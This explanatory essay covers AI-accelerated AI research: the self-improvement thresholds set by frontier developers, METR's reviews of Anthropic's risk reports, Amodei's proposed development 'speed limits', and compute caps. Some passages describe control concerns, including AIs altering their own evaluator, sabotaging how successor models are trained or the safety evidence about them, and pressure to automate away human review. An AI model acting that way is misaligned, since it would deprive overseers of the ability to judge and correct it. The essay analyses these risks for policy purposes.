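If compute still rose only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, making three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. If labour and experiments count equally, as Cotra assumes, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Doubling their productivity would therefore fall far short of what is needed, and Anthropic warns against confusing the two.

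The test requires a lot of judgement. For example, METR's estimate of a doubling depended heavily on the choice of baseline and models. The second condition is easier to meet, because AI's role only has to be plausible. Even if Tadepalli is right that AI directly accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration, many people would call that substantial.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public safety roadmap. For example, it plans to log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. An outside reviewer must also examine any significantly redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold.

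Anthropic promises to delay development only under narrower conditions. If it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company reasons that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

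OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reached "Critical" if it was equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it let the company produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

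A fivefold pace is much harder to reach than a doubling. If larger training runs supply a third of normal progress, as assumed earlier, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast (⅓ + ⅔ × 7 = 5). If research labor and experiments have equal weight and the number of experiments stays the same, researchers would have to work 49 times as fast, compared with 6.3 times for a doubling.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also set separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. AI reached the first by substantially speeding up AI progress, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It reached the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

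### Crossing a threshold before anyone announces it

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked partial automation. AI might speed up research substantially, and so increase the risk, before it could do all of it alone. METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also recommended measures that would reveal progress earlier.

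By August, Anthropic was publicly estimating that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version of the report that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. Its two main findings were that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a model can help speed up research without being able to cause a catastrophe, and an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

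On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded on 6 November, using only public documents, that the company seemed to have met it already. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

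If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic announced it 118 days late. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken almost eight months. The delay is a reason to set thresholds well below the point of danger, since a company may need months to agree that it has passed one.

The announcement had not led to a new policy by 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the company was considering a policy change to preserve human control and said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

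### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive recommended in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

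As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

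A fixed wait is an artificial bottleneck, and its effect grows as the rest of the loop gets faster. In an earlier example, the first training run took two months and each later run took 20 percent less time than the last, so any number of generations could fit into ten months. The next table adds a wait between each model and the start of the next run.

| Wait after each model | Generations trained within ten months |
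|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 14 days | 6 |
| 60 days | 3 |
| 90 days | 2 |

The table exaggerates the effect of the rule because the rule keeps only the newest model out of capabilities research. People and older models can continue preparing the next run. The wait begins when a company finishes training a model, so improvements that need no training might not trigger it. AIDE², for instance, improved its research agent's scaffold in eight days without changing any weights.

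The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the capability level he fears. Six such waits would add 84 days. The waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add between 360 and 540 days, which is far more useful but still too short if alignment research needs many years.

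The six-week training delay probably achieves even less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. This is plausibly because research continues during the delay, so a model that starts training in January can use better methods than one that started in November. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress with very uncertain inputs, but even if it is five times too low, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by about two weeks at most.

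Lifland still calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction, but his main disagreement is about scale. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

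### What partial self-improvement lets people measure

A developer that expects partial self-improvement can track it component by component, for instance with the measures Anthropic has proposed. It would also help to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, safety research would fall behind capabilities research even though both had sped up.

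Another useful measure is how often AI's mistakes get past human reviewers. If an engineer merges eight times as much code with the same number of errors per line, and reviewers still catch 90 percent of them, eight times as many errors reach the finished software. Reviewers would have to catch almost 99 percent to keep that number constant.

People can intervene in every component that still depends on them. A developer can refuse to let agents change their own evaluator, and a government can require a review before a large training run. These measures could work well for years before a superintelligence controls everything, but someone who assumes it will soon do so might neglect them.

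Developers have a growing incentive to let AI improve any part of the process that has been left out, because that part accounts for more of the remaining cost as everything else improves. If that part is human review, a company under competitive pressure has the strongest reason to automate it when review is the main thing slowing AI down. Review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A safety plan that relies on human approval should therefore specify who may remove that requirement and on what evidence.

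A threshold based on the pace of progress can also miss a change in what an AI controls. If an AI gained the ability to alter its own evaluator, progress might continue at the same rate for months. Anthropic covers this danger under a separate threshold, for AI systems that could carry out catastrophic sabotage. It is especially concerned about AIs inside AI companies that could manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

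Outsiders face longer delays. The measured rise in Anthropic's rate of progress was about 1.7-fold before Mowshowitz and others could see scores from the latest unreleased models, and about 1.9-fold afterwards. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models are difficult to test, which adds to the uncertainty, as do the redactions in METR's assessment.

### Warning time and compute caps under each assumption

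The two assumptions lead to different answers about how much warning to expect and whether limiting research compute would help.

| | If an AI can improve every component | If some components stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning would developers get? | Possibly weeks once software improves rapidly, but years before an AI could run its own chip industry | Probably months or more, if they track the right components and act on what they find |
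| Would a cap on research compute help? | It would buy time until the AI needed fewer experiments or obtained other chips | Yes, especially if extra researchers can't replace experiments |

How useful a warning is depends on how quickly people can recognise a change and respond. Suppose this takes four months, roughly the delay in Anthropic's case. In that time, capability grows by 26 percent if it doubles every year, but 16-fold if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, the safeguards people agree on may be designed for a system that has already been replaced.

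Full self-improvement makes monthly doublings easier to sustain, but partial self-improvement could also produce them temporarily. A developer that expects some components to stay fixed can therefore count on an eventual slowdown more than on an early warning. Hardware is the exception to this lack of warning, because people would have years to notice an AI building its own chip supply.

The effect of a compute cap depends on whether extra research labour can make up for missing experiments. Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's research labour by 100, and its experimental compute grows tenfold without a cap but stays constant with one. The earlier formulas then give these speeds of algorithmic progress, relative to the starting pace.

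| | Elasticity of substitution 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows tenfold | 35 | 28 | 18 |
| Compute capped | 12.6 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| Reduction due to the cap | 2.8-fold | 4.6-fold | 9.2-fold |

The cap helps in every case, but it keeps the pace below a doubling only in the last one. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Tadepalli's analysis provides some evidence that a cap would already matter. If research compute accounts for 36 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, keeping that compute on its old trend would have reduced the acceleration from a factor of 2 to about 1.6 (2^0.64), below the company's threshold.

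With full self-improvement, these figures would apply only at first. An AI that could redesign its learning method might find ways to learn as much from a hundredth of the experiments, and one that controlled factories could make its own chips. The cap would still delay both, because the AI would have to do the research for them with the compute it was allowed. A cap could therefore help prevent full self-improvement for as long as people enforced it.

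A cap on research compute would be difficult to enforce even without a superintelligence. A laboratory could move experiments onto chips it normally uses to serve customers, or rent chips from someone else. If the cap covered only the leading laboratories' research budgets, most of the world's AI compute would probably remain available to a developer or an AI.
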